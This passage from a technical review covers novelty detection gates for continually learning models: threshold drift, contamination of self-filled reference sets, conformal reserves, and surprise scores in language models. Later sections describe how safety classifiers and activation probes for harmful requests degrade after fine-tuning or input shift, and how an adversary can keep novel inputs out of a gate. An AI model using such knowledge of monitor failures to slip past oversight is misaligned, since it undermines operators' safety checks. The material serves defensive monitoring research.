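These signals fade with exposure, which suits exploration, but a gate's signal should fade when the model has learned the right thing. The predictor in random network distillation never uses the classifier's labels, so its error on bicycles would fall at the same rate if every bicycle were labeled "pedestrian".

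An exploration bonus also has no threshold to keep calibrated. Burda and colleagues divided the bonus by a running standard deviation because its scale varied so much over time. This keeps the rewards at a manageable size, but it doesn't keep constant the share of familiar inputs that score above a given value.

The scope that Guérin and colleagues define distinguishes learning from exposure, but measuring it requires correct labels. An operator with a labelled sample of each taught class can test after every update whether the model has learned, mislearned or forgotten bicycles. Guérin and colleagues also found that monitors work better when fitted without the training images that the classifier gets wrong. The same step would suit a gate whose model should relearn what it has forgotten, because leaving forgotten images out of the reference set makes the gate more likely to flag similar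 ones.

### What a frozen encoder can't detect

The alternative is to take the score from a separate encoder that never changes. A bad update to the model then can't make an unfamiliar image look familiar, and forgetting can't make a familiar image look unfamiliar. The operator can also keep stored features and compare this month's scores with last year's. But a frozen encoder can detect only differences that its features capture.

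In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used its features to detect dogs as novel. The Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. Training had never required the network to tell cats from dogs, so their features overlapped. On larger networks trained on 1,000 classes, they fitted a linear classifier directly to familiar and novel features, which no real detector could do. Even this classifier couldn't cleanly separate the harder novel images from familiar ones.

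Some of the error came from useless features rather than missing ones. Keeping only the directions that best separated a given novel set raised the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But the best directions for one novel set made detection worse on others, so nobody can choose them in advance.

These results are evidence against using a classifier's own features to detect novelty, whether or not those features are frozen. Learning to recognize dogs later can lead a model to develop features that separate them from cats, but a frozen encoder will never develop them.

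Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) argue in *COSTARR* that training shrinks the weights on features that don't help to separate the known classes, including some that would have revealed an unknown class. Their detector improved when it used features from both before and after this shrinking. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) reports that detectors that look for the absence of familiar features consistently miss anomalies made of features the pretrained encoder doesn't capture.

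Training the encoder without labels can make the problem worse. In *Can We Ignore Labels In Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2025) prove that if a training task needs only information that is independent of the labels, the most compact representation for that task contains no information about the labels. A detector built on that representation cannot separate familiar labels from novel ones, a failure they call label blindness. Real encoders keep more than the minimum, so Yang and colleagues tested several, treating a random quarter of the classes in each dataset as novel. The table gives AUROC in percent.

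| Detector | Facial expressions | Car models | Foods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence of a classifier trained with labels | 70.8 | 69.2 | 78.8 |
| Nearest neighbour, encoder trained without labels | 52.0 | 52.5 | 61.1 |
| CLIPN, pretrained on captioned images, best of three scores | 58.7 | 81.1 | 84.9 |

The encoder in the second row learned to match altered copies of the same photograph, which it can do by recognising a face and ignoring the expression. CLIPN, which wasn't trained on any of these datasets, beat the labelled classifier on cars and foods. Yang and colleagues attribute this to its captions, which often name foods and makes of car but rarely describe facial expressions. The encoder trained without labels did well when the novel images came from a quite different dataset, so standard benchmarks can hide its weakness.

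A broad pretrained encoder is a good choice for a camera that might record a new kind of vehicle, but a poor one for distinctions that rarely appear in its training data. An operator can test whether an encoder suits the task beforehand by holding out some known classes, as Yang and colleagues did.

Running both kinds of detector gives some protection. If the frozen encoder places an image close to the bicycles the model was taught, but the model has low confidence in it, the model may have forgotten bicycles. If the model is confident but the image is far from everything it was taught, its confidence is suspect. In both cases, the image is worth labeling. Neither check helps much if the taught examples are wrong.

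### When the detector fills its own reference set

There is a sensible reason to let a detector learn from what it flags. *Continual Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Doorenbos, Sznitman and Márquez-Neila, 2024) gives the example of a detector attached to a chest X-ray scanner. The detector is far more likely to receive badly taken X-rays than pictures of the ocean. The typical faults depend on the scanner and the people using it, so no outlier set collected beforehand will match them.

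Their system starts with a detector fitted only to familiar images. At each step, the current detector labels everything collected since deployment as familiar or novel, and the next detector trains on those labels. The system gives the examples labeled novel little weight while there are few of them, or while resampling them changes their estimated covariance a lot. This protects it against small samples but not against wrong labels, since 200 familiar images mislabeled as novel can still give a stable estimate.

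The system outperformed methods from several related fields. But the tests ran for only five or ten steps, and 10% to 25% of the new images were novel. Balachandran uses a model of how such sets go wrong to show that novelty is much more dangerous when it is rarer.

#### A model of self-contamination

A detector can store the most unfamiliar-looking inputs of each batch as examples of novelty and score later inputs partly by their resemblance to these examples. If it stores a familiar input by mistake, similar familiar inputs will look more novel, so it is more likely to store them too.

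Let ρ be the share of the set that is wrong. Balachandran models the chance that the next admission is wrong as

q(ρ) = a + bρ.

Here a is the chance of a wrong admission when the set is clean, and b is the strength of the feedback. If a batch makes up a fraction γ of the set after it has been added, the wrong share moves on average by γ(q(ρ) − ρ). It rises when new admissions are worse than the existing set and falls when they are better. It settles where q(ρ) = ρ, which gives

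ρ* = a / (1 − b),

or 100% if the formula gives more than 1. If b is 1 or more, even the smallest a eventually leads to 100%.

If a = 0.02 and b = 0.90, 2% of admissions are wrong when the set is clean. The set gets worse when 10% of it is wrong, because 11% of admissions are then wrong, and it improves when 30% of it is wrong, because 29% of admissions are. The set's error rate settles at a/(1 − b) = 0.02/0.10, or 20%, which is ten times the initial error rate of 2%.

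With a = 0.05 and b = 0.95, 52.5% of admissions are wrong when half the set is wrong, and 90.5% are wrong when 90% of the set is. New admissions are always slightly worse than the set, so the wrong share of the set climbs to 0.05/0.05, or 100%. If the set holds 1,000 examples and each batch replaces 20 of them at random, the share takes about 700 batches to get halfway to 100% from where it started. An operator could easily mistake the early stages for ordinary noise.

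#### What the measurements show

Balachandran measured this relationship in the 96 settings described earlier. A straight line fitted almost perfectly, with slopes between 0.93 and 0.96. With the pooled values, a = 0.048 and b = 0.947, the formula predicts that 91% of the examples in the supposedly novel set are familiar. The measured share was over 90% in the tests with bursts and a base rate of 10% or less.

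With slopes this close to 1, small differences matter a great deal. If a stays at 0.048, a slope of 0.93 gives 69% wrong and a slope of 0.96 gives 100%. The slopes also combine results from four base rates, and separating these changes the explanation:

| Base rate | a | b | Wrong share without feedback (b = 0) | Wrong share with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.94 | 0.03 | 94% | 97% |
| 5% | 0.51 | 0.42 | 51% | 88% |
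| 10% | 0.17 | 0.77 | 17% | 74% |
| 50% | 0.02 | 0.90 | 2% | 20% |

Every slope here is below the pooled slope of 0.947. Pooling makes feedback look stronger than it is, because streams with rare novelty have both more contaminated sets and more wrong admissions. At a base rate of 1%, feedback adds only 3 points of contamination, and the set would be ruined even without it. Feedback does the most damage at a base rate of 10%, where it raises contamination from 17% to 74%.

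Rare novelty does so much harm because these detectors admit a fixed fraction of every batch. Suppose a stream has 100 batches of 100 inputs, 1% of them novel, and the detector admits ten inputs per batch. If each batch has one novel input, 900 of the 1,000 admissions are wrong even if the detector ranks inputs perfectly. Bursts are the worst case. If all 100 novel inputs arrive in one batch, the detector can admit only ten of them, and the other 99 batches add 990 familiar inputs, so at least 99% of the admitted set is wrong.

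In streams with bursts and base rates up to 10%, the detector with updates had an average AUROC 0.163 lower than the same detector without them. A repeat with new random seeds gave a loss of 0.114, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but 84% of the repeat runs still got worse. At a base rate of 1%, all 96 settings got worse, one of them by 0.41. In a smaller test, raising the admitted fraction from 5% to 50% increased the average loss from 0.08 to 0.37.

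The contaminated detectors also flagged almost nothing, so their false-alarm rates were close to zero. An operator who monitored only false alarms would think the detectors had improved.

Balachandran also reports that the theory predicted the critical base rate to within a factor of about three in all 96 settings. This was an easy test because the critical rate is the lowest tested rate at which at least half the set ends up wrong. Contamination is greatest at 1%, the lowest rate tested, so the critical rate is 1% wherever there is one.

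Detectors that store the most familiar-looking inputs as examples of familiarity have the opposite problem, and are most at risk during long periods when novel inputs are common. When novelty was rare, they lost only 0.026 of AUROC, because there were few novel inputs to admit by mistake. But the feedback slope rose from 0.04 when 5% of inputs were novel to 0.96 when 50% were.

### Judging admission against a frozen reserve

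The feedback disappears if the set doesn't affect what enters it. Balachandran's gate uses a fixed scoring rule to compare each candidate only with a reserve of known familiar examples collected before deployment. It can store what it admits, but it never uses the stored examples to decide what to admit later.

The gate computes a conformal p-value against the reserve and converts it to an e-value, a measure of evidence that averages at most about 1 for familiar inputs. In the main settings, e = 0.1 × p^(−0.9). For a batch of 64 inputs, the gate finds the largest k for which the k-th largest e-value is at least 640/k, and admits the k inputs with the largest e-values. An input therefore needs an e-value of at least 10, which means a p-value of about 0.006 or less. With a reserve of 1,500, at most seven reserve examples can look at least as unfamiliar as the input. There is no quota, so a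 batch without novel inputs usually adds nothing.

The guarantee limits how many familiar inputs get in. With these settings, and with 95% confidence over the draw of the reserve, the average is at most 0.62 per batch. This limit holds regardless of what is already in the set, how common novel inputs are or what order inputs arrive in, even if an adversary chooses the novel inputs. In 4,800 test runs, the wrong share never exceeded 11.1%.

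The guarantee on the share of admitted inputs that are wrong is weaker, because it depends on how many inputs the gate admits. If the gate admits ten per batch on average, at most about 6% are wrong in the long run, but if it admits one per batch, the limit rises to 62%. When novelty is rare, the proof is therefore less reassuring than the measured results, which are good.

The main assumption is that familiar inputs remain exchangeable with the reserve. In the experiments, the reserve came from the same held-out data as the familiar part of the stream. Most operators have only older data, and if the familiar inputs have drifted since then, the gate will admit more of them. All the experiments also used a frozen scoring rule on stored features from fixed encoders, so they don't cover a gate whose scores come from the model it trains.

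Safety also prevents some learning. With a reserve of 1,500, the smallest possible p-value is 1/1,501, which gives an e-value of about 72. Admitting k inputs requires e-values of at least 640/k, so the gate can't admit anything unless at least nine inputs in the batch qualify together. It can therefore admit a burst of bicycles but not a lone one. Admitting a single input from a batch of 64 would take a reserve of about 17,000.

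An adversary can keep novel inputs out of the set but can't fill it with familiar ones. When Balachandran moved novel inputs most of the way towards their nearest familiar examples, the detection rate fell from 61.5% to 0.4%, while the set stayed free of familiar inputs. A model behind such a gate would learn almost nothing new, and checking the set for contamination wouldn't reveal the problem.

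Using the clean set as a second test also did not raise the median detection rate, and splitting the false-alarm allowance between the two tests lowered detection by about 11 points. If detection were the only goal, it would have been simpler not to adapt at all, but a gate admits examples so that the model can learn from them.

### A familiar set that has to grow

A frozen reserve solves the problem only while the model's familiar classes stay the same, and the purpose of a gate is to change them. In the earlier stream, 60 of every 1,000 images show bicycles, 30 show scooters and 10 show other unfamiliar things. If the reserve contains only cars and pedestrians, the frozen detector still flags 80% of the bicycles and scooters, or 72 of the 90, after the model has learned them. The false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 11.8%, and only 8 of the 125 flags are for images that are still unfamiliar.

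The reserve therefore has to include bicycles. If the detector chooses which images to add as bicycles, its earlier decisions again influence its later ones. A few scooters added by mistake will make other scooters look familiar, and the model may never learn scooters as a separate class.

#### Checking each admission

The most direct solution is for people to check examples before they enter the reference set. Caldarella, Ricci and Aljundi (2023), in *Incremental Object-Based Novelty Detection with Feedback Loop*, tested this with object detectors of the kind used in self-driving cars. Annotators confirm or reject each decision that an object is known or unknown, without having to name the object or draw a box around it. A small network on top of the frozen object detector then retrains on all the answers so far. This lowered the share of unknown objects accepted as known by about 64% and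 left the recognition of known objects unchanged.

The objects need little storage, at about 4 kB each, or 4 GB for a million. The main burden is the labour. A yes-or-no answer is enough in this system because the known classes never change, but a gate that has to learn a new class, such as bicycles, needs someone to say that the object is a bicycle.

Imperfect checking can work. Suppose reviewers remove 90% of wrong admissions and keep all the correct ones. In the example with a = 0.05 and b = 0.95, a set that starts clean then settles at about 0.6% wrong instead of 100%. But with the values measured at a base rate of 1%, the same reviewers would still leave 71% of the set wrong, because so few candidates are novel. To get that down to 10%, they would have to remove over 99% of the mistakes. When novelty is rare, checking can't work with a fixed admission quota.

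A verified set can still be unrepresentative, because people who check only flagged images never see the bicycles that the detector missed. Suppose the detector caught the 80% of bicycles that looked most unfamiliar, and the bicycles keep the same ranking by unfamiliarity after the model learns them. A threshold set to flag 5% of the stored bicycles will then flag only 4% of all bicycles, or 1% if the detector had caught only 20% of them. The threshold is too high, so more novel inputs will pass.

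#### Mixing labels with the detector's own guesses

People may not need to check every input. CONCLAD, the system by Rios and colleagues, sends ambiguous inputs to people for labelling and automatically labels those it is most confident about. After each batch, it uses both kinds of label to model the new classes, then permanently adds those classes to the familiar set. The image encoder stays frozen. In the main comparisons, people labelled only 0.625% or 1.25% of the new images.

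Removing the detector's own labels lowered AUROC by an average of 16.8 points over four datasets. Spending the whole labelling budget at the start and letting the system label the rest in one step lowered it by 11.2 points, which suggests that repeated small corrections limit the spread of errors. Requesting labels for random images instead of ambiguous ones lowered it by 3.9 points. However, a third of the classes in each batch were new, whereas Balachandran's detectors failed because novelty was rare. Rios and colleagues also leave out changes in the appearance of old classes.

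The intrusion detection system by Fuhrman and colleagues uses clustering and a store of clean traffic to give each unlabelled example a provisional label. It trains its features on these labels but fits the detector only to clean traffic. This keeps labelling mistakes out of the reference set, but they can still affect the scores through the features. The system also keeps provisional labels from earlier periods, because performance falls without them, so an old mistake can go on influencing training.

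#### Keeping versions

Another option is to freeze the reference set between scheduled updates and keep every old version. Between updates, the detector's decisions can't affect the reference set, so the argument for the frozen reserve still applies to the classes in the current version. If a version turns out to contain scooters labelled as bicycles, the operator can go back to the previous one and retrain. If the reference set changed after every input, there would be no such clean version to go back to.

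Keeping versions of the set slows the feedback but doesn't stop it. Suppose the detector rebuilds the whole set at each update by judging candidates against the previous version, with a = 0.05 and b = 0.95. The wrong share of the set is 5% after one update, 23% after five and 64% after twenty, so somebody has to check each version before it is used.

The operator can also keep a separate frozen reserve for each class and flag an input only if it looks novel against all of them. A familiar input is then flagged only if it fails the test for its own class, so its chance of a false alarm is at most the chosen rate. But each added class gives novel inputs another chance to pass as familiar. If a novel input had an independent 2% chance of resembling each class, it would pass 64% of the time with 50 classes. If the scores come from the changing model, the operator must also rescore every reserve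 after each update.

#### Labels that don't depend on the detector

The strongest protection is a reserve chosen without using the detector. The operator can fill it with every bicycle found in the random audits described earlier, whether or not the gate flagged it. This removes both the feedback and the selection bias, and gives the operator correct labels for checking whether the model has really learned bicycles.

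The number of labels needed depends on how common the class is. If bicycles make up 6% of images, finding 99 of them means labeling about 1,650 random images. A class that makes up 0.1% requires about 99,000. An independent reserve is therefore practical for common classes. For rare ones, it is usually more practical to collect flagged examples, have people check them, and accept that the false-alarm guarantee doesn't cover that class.

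## What changes when the model is a language model?

A language model needs no separate novelty detector, because its average surprisal over a passage can serve as the novelty score. This average, called surprise here and measured in nats (units of the natural logarithm), is also the loss that ordinary training minimises, so each update directly changes the score.

The scale depends on the kind of text as well as on what the model knows. *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (Saka, 2026) reports an average of about 3.1 nats per token on books and 2.3 on court opinions. A threshold of 2.7 would tend to flag books and pass opinions, whatever they contained.

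### Surprise also falls on text the model hasn't read

Saka trained language models on each document as they processed it. The model scored each 128-token chunk, using the previous 2,048 tokens as context, and then took one gradient step on that chunk. Each score was therefore for text the model had not yet trained on. Saka reset the weights at the start of every document.

These updates lowered the average surprise of Qwen3-1.7B by 0.216 nats, or 7%, over 98 books, and lowered it on every book. The drop was already present in the first tenth of a book (2.98 nats against 3.11 without updates) and was larger in the last tenth (2.86 against 3.10). But the updates didn't help two larger models answer questions about parts of a document they could no longer see. Saka concludes that the updates taught style and vocabulary. A new fact late in a book can therefore score as more familiar just because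 the model has adapted to the author's style, and a threshold set before reading would miss more such facts.

The size of this drift depends on the architecture. Surprise fell by less than 1% in two models that replace most of their attention layers with layers that keep a running memory. Saka attributes this to the memory already adapting to the document, which leaves little for the gradient step to add.

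Resetting the weights before each document makes the drift fairly easy to calibrate, though Saka didn't try it. The operator could have the model read 99 familiar documents with the updates switched on, then compare each new chunk's score with the scores of the chunks at the same position in those documents. Every document starts from the same weights, so if the documents are exchangeable, so are their scores at each position. The conformal guarantee then holds even though the model is learning, but it no longer applies once updates carry over from one document to the next.

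### Autolearn keeps its first threshold

In Autolearn, the updates do carry over. The model writes questions and answers about each passage that scores above the threshold of 1.65, checks them against what it already knows, and trains on the passage and the answers that pass. All 40 flagged passages contributed training examples, so in practice the threshold alone determined which passages the model learned from.

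Choi didn't reset the threshold after training, but acknowledges that it drifts as the model learns and needs periodic recalibration. Choi leaves automatic adjustment to future work. The table shows average surprise before and after three passes through the training data.

| Passages | Before | After | Fell below 1.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 that the model trained on | 2.184 | 1.993 | 4 |
| 5 that it never trained on | 1.869 | 1.777 | 0 |

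Surprise on the untrained passages fell by 0.092 nats, about half as much as on the trained ones. None of the five crossed the threshold. But if each further round of training lowered surprise by the same amount, their average would drop below 1.65 in the third round, and the gate would start passing unlearned material as familiar.

After training, 16 of the 20 passages were still above the threshold, so the gate would flag them again. The four that fell below it had started close, between 1.66 and 1.76. Choi expects more training to bring the others down too, but the score depends heavily on exposure to the exact wording. When the model trained on the questions and answers without the passages, it did about as well on most test questions, but perplexity (the exponential of surprise) fell by only 6%, compared with 10% to 12% when the passages were included. Choi notes that the gate would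 keep flagging those passages.

Rewording a passage can also raise its novelty score. Before training, paraphrases of the passages had about 2.2 times the perplexity of the originals, which adds about 0.79 nats per token. That is almost twice the gap between the average known passage's score of 1.25 and the threshold. A calibration set should therefore include familiar facts in wording the model hasn't trained on, or the gate will raise too many false alarms when those facts are reworded.

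The detector can be recalibrated by rescoring known passages after every write, but Choi's 20 passages are too few to set a precise threshold. At a 5% target, the conformal threshold would be the highest of the 20 scores, and the true false-alarm rate would have a 90% chance of lying between 0.3% and 14%. The passages should also come from the field the model has been learning about. If that is mostly cardiology, the model's surprise scores have probably fallen more there than elsewhere, and a threshold refitted on general science would be too high for cardiology.

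Rolling conformal prediction would be practical here because Autolearn trains only a small set of added weights, so each stored version would take up roughly 13 MB.

### Surprise can fall without the fact being learned

In *Beyond Perplexity*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen3 models on sentences containing invented access codes, with one training step per sentence. Surprise fell by 1.0 to 1.2 nats per token on the sentences and by 0.5 to 0.7 on the correct answers, but none of the models produced a correct code in 48 test questions. A drop of one nat is about the difference in surprise between unfamiliar and known passages in Choi's test, so a similar gate could classify such a sentence as familiar after one step.

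A stronger update raised the smallest model's recall to 73%, but the model then passed only 10% of unrelated control questions, down from 98%. An update that disruptive would probably also change the scores of familiar text.

*In-Cell Learning* (2026) reports a milder case after training a released model on eight programming libraries, one at a time. Accuracy rose by 10.7 points on libraries the model knew poorly but by only 2.7 on the one it knew best, although the training loss fell normally there too. One library is weak evidence, but the result also suggests that low surprise on a passage doesn't guarantee that the model can answer questions about it. An operator should therefore test the model with questions before adding newly taught passages to the familiar set.

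### Scaling the update instead of cutting it off

Some designs have no threshold. Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, add a memory network that keeps learning while the language model reads. The memory has a loss ℓ, which measures how badly it recalls the information linked to a token, and the gradient of that loss serves as the surprise. The memory M changes after each token as follows:

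Sₜ = ηₜSₜ₋₁ − θₜ∇ℓ(Mₜ₋₁; xₜ)

Mₜ = Mₜ₋₁ + Sₜ

Here θ controls the effect of the current surprise, and η controls how much earlier surprise carries over, so the memory also learns from the tokens just after a surprising one. Both depend on the input. The full design also makes old memories decay.

There is no threshold to go out of date, but the scale of the gradient still matters. If learning halves the typical gradient, an equally unfamiliar input will change the memory half as much unless θ compensates. There is also no false-alarm rate to control, because every familiar token causes a small update. If 1% of inputs are novel and each causes an update ten times as large as a familiar input does, familiar inputs still account for 91% of the total size of the updates, though some of their updates may cancel out.

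*Decision Titan* (2026) uses the same kind of update in reinforcement learning, with separate gates for writing, forgetting and momentum. *Prospective Hindsight* (2026), also a reinforcement-learning method, multiplies each example's loss by 1 + α × surprise. This weight never falls below 1 and returns to 1 as the model's predictions come to match the outcomes. An error in the surprise scale therefore affects only the extra weight, and ordinary training continues.

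Scaling the learning rate by surprise may not help much. In a test on 20 books, Saka compared a constant learning rate of 0.001 with two versions that raised or lowered the rate according to surprise. The constant rate reduced loss by 0.171 nats, and both surprise-scaled versions reduced it by 0.144. On 40 court opinions, the reductions were 0.099 nats with the constant rate and 0.076 with surprise scaling.

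Saka's explanation is that scaling roughly halved the average learning rate and gained nothing from giving surprising text more weight. The most surprising tokens in court opinions, for example, were docket numbers. Saka's other runs support this. Constant rates of 0.0003 and 0.001 gave reductions of 0.121 and 0.171, so a constant rate of 0.0005 should give about 0.14, almost the same as the scaled versions. But Saka didn't test a hard cut-off, and unlike Titans models, these models hadn't been trained to use their own updates.

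### A threshold that resets itself

Swamynathan (2026), in *SR-TTT Does Not Learn Retrieval*, tested a threshold that moves with the scale of the errors. The model updates some of its weights as it reads, and a filter copies a token into a separate store when the token's error is above a running estimate of the 95th percentile. The paper corrects and retracts an earlier one by the same author, which had reported large gains from this design.

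Swamynathan hid a string of digits in a long story and checked how many were in the store at the end. When the digits came a tenth of the way through, the store held 0% to 1% of them. When they came halfway through the two longer stories, it held 49% to 66%. Early in a story, the weights have adapted to very little, so every token has a high error and the digits don't stand out.

The store has a fixed capacity, so it may have discarded some early digits, but the filter also flagged fewer of them. The share it flagged during training fell from about 38% to between 7% and 9% as Swamynathan moved the digits earlier. The models had only 15.8 million weights, and the results come from one training seed.

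A running percentile keeps the share of flagged tokens roughly steady but doesn't control the miss rate. Swamynathan suggests comparing each token's surprise with what is normal at that position. That would correct for the high errors at the start, but would help only if the digits still stood out from other early tokens.

### Moving a threshold to another model

Talukder and Haque (2026), in *When to Assist and What to Suggest*, studied gates that decide when an assistant should offer a hint during a conversation. These gates don't detect novelty, but they also compare a model's score with a threshold. On 28,058 decision points, of which 12% called for a hint, the six candidate models needed very different thresholds for the same false-alarm rate:

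| Gate model | 1% false alarms | 2% false alarms | 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270M | 0.255 | 0.205 | 0.060 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.445 | 0.355 | 0.100 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.715 | 0.640 | 0.445 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.755 | 0.680 | 0.360 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.780 | 0.710 | 0.350 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 0.785 | 0.725 | 0.370 |

The thresholds that give 2% false alarms differ by a factor of 3.5. If an operator replaced Gemma-3-1B with Llama-3.2-1B and kept the threshold of 0.355, false alarms would rise from 2% to just over 10%. The opposite swap would reduce them to below 1%, but the gate would miss more of the moments that needed a hint. In the worst case, Gemma-3-270M lost 28.0 points of F1 when it used another model's threshold.

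These results come from swapping one model for another, so they don't show how far a single update would move the threshold of a model that keeps learning. A comparison of two versions of RoBERTa-large comes a little closer. With the same context length and number of passes through the data, one training recipe gave a 2% threshold of 0.640 and another gave 0.820. Using 0.640 with the second version would give a false alarm rate between 5% and 10%. Training alone can therefore move the threshold a long way, although these were separate runs with quite different methods.

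### Correcting for new inputs without labels

In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) studied the opposite situation, a fixed model whose inputs change. Leong tested a monitor on four classifiers that score prompts for harmfulness. The monitor compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with an early reference sample and raised an alarm when the two distributions differed too much.

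In 87% of 800 runs, the monitor raised its first alarm only after the change and raised none on a matching stream with no change. With windows of 100 scores, it took about 40 inputs on average to detect the change. But the reference prompts were harmless and the new ones mostly harmful, so the test resembles a burst of novel inputs more than a gradual change in familiar ones.

The monitor's own threshold also needed calibration. The monitor's rate of false alarms about a shift in the stream rose from 4.3% to 23.4% when harmless prompts came from a mixture of five sources. This rate does not count harmless prompts that the classifier wrongly flagged. Leong recommends recalibrating the monitor on representative traffic.

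After an alarm, Leong tried to correct a conformal threshold without new labels by giving more weight to calibration examples that resembled recent inputs. The ideal weight for an example is

w(x) = p_recent(x) / p_old(x),

the ratio of its probability among recent inputs to its probability among old ones. Leong estimated this ratio by training a simple classifier to tell old inputs from recent ones, using the safety classifier's internal features, and limited the weights to between 0.1 and 10.

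For three of the four safety classifiers, this reweighting failed without any visible error. With 768 to 4,096 features and only a few hundred examples, the simple classifier separated old from recent inputs perfectly. Every calibration example got the minimum weight of 0.1, which is equivalent to no reweighting. The effective sample size, a standard check, looked ideal at 300 out of 300. In a control with one of the three, Leong split unchanged inputs at random, and the simple classifier still reached 94% accuracy on its training examples but did little better than chance on other examples.

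Reducing the features to 32 dimensions raised coverage, the share of inputs whose prediction set contained the true label, on one type of shift. Coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for one safety classifier and from 69.0% to 89.5% for another, against a target of 90%. But all the calibration examples were harmless and all the new ones harmful, so these gains don't show that the method can correct for drift in familiar inputs alone.

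If the model has also been learning, the operator would first have to recompute the features of the old inputs with the new model. Otherwise the simple classifier could distinguish old inputs from recent ones by which version of the model processed them.

### Detectors that read internal activations

A detector can also read a language model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes a prompt. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested how model changes affect such detectors. Duan trained linear probes, which score a prompt by a weighted sum of its activations, then updated the model without changing the probes. Duan had trained the probes to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, and personal information, and to distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them.

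The full test had 2,520 cells, each combining a model, a probe's task, an update, a layer and a random seed. The two models had about 2 billion and 7 billion weights. Some updates quantised the model, which stores its weights less precisely to save memory. The others fine-tuned the model, or a quantised version of it, with LoRA, which trains small added matrices.

| Update | Cells | AUC fell by at least 0.05 | AUC ended below 0.70 |
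|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation, all types | 840 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA merged into the weights | 720 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| LoRA on a quantised model | 240 | 53.8% | 13.75% |

AUC is the probe's AUROC on its own task. The damage varied widely between tasks, with large drops in AUC in 57% of cells for personal information but only 8% for telling unsafe requests from safe lookalikes. Fine-tuning therefore often harmed the probe's ranking of inputs, which resetting a threshold can't repair. The figures don't show how many false alarms the old threshold would have produced after fine-tuning.

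The information the probes needed was usually still there. In 42 cells, probes retrained on the updated model recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC. Duan then tried to restore the old probes without any labels, by realigning the activations:

1. Run the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models.
2. Fit a map A that turns each new activation into an approximation of the old one.
3. For every later prompt, apply A to the new model's activations and give the result to the old probe.

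Suppose the probe reads only the first of two activations. The old model gives (4, 1) for a harmful prompt and (1, 3) for a harmless one, so the probe scores them 4 and 1. If an update swaps the two activations, the scores become 1 and 3, and the harmless prompt now scores higher. A map that swaps the activations back restores the original scores. Fitting it requires only the old and new models' activations on the same prompts, with no harmfulness labels.

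In a smaller test of 216 cells, 111 needed repair, and realignment repaired all of them. The criterion was lenient, since a repair counted if it recovered half of the lost AUC or brought AUC above 0.70, but typical results were much better. For personal information, AUC returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, against 0.855 before the update. Random maps and maps fitted to mismatched pairs made the probes much worse, so the correct pairing mattered.

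Realignment might also help a novelty detector that measures distances between activations, but Duan tested only probes for fixed tasks, so this is an inference. The operator could map new activations back to the old space and keep using the stored class means and covariances. The map would have to be accurate in more directions than for a linear probe, which needs only one to be right. Mahalanobis distance uses all of them and gives extra weight to those in which familiar inputs vary little. The prompts used to fit the map contain the least information about those directions, which may be where novel inputs stand out.

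The map would also change the scale of the distances. Suppose it is a least-squares fit that recovers 90% of the variance in each of 64 independent, normally distributed features. Familiar inputs would then have squared distances about 10% smaller, and a threshold set for 5% false alarms would give about 1%. The operator would have to rescore a calibration set through the map.

The larger difference is that a harmful request stays harmful after an update, whereas a novel input may have become familiar. If the model has just learned about a new drug, even a perfect map would put prompts about that drug back where the old model placed them, and they would keep being flagged until the operator added examples to the detector's familiar set.
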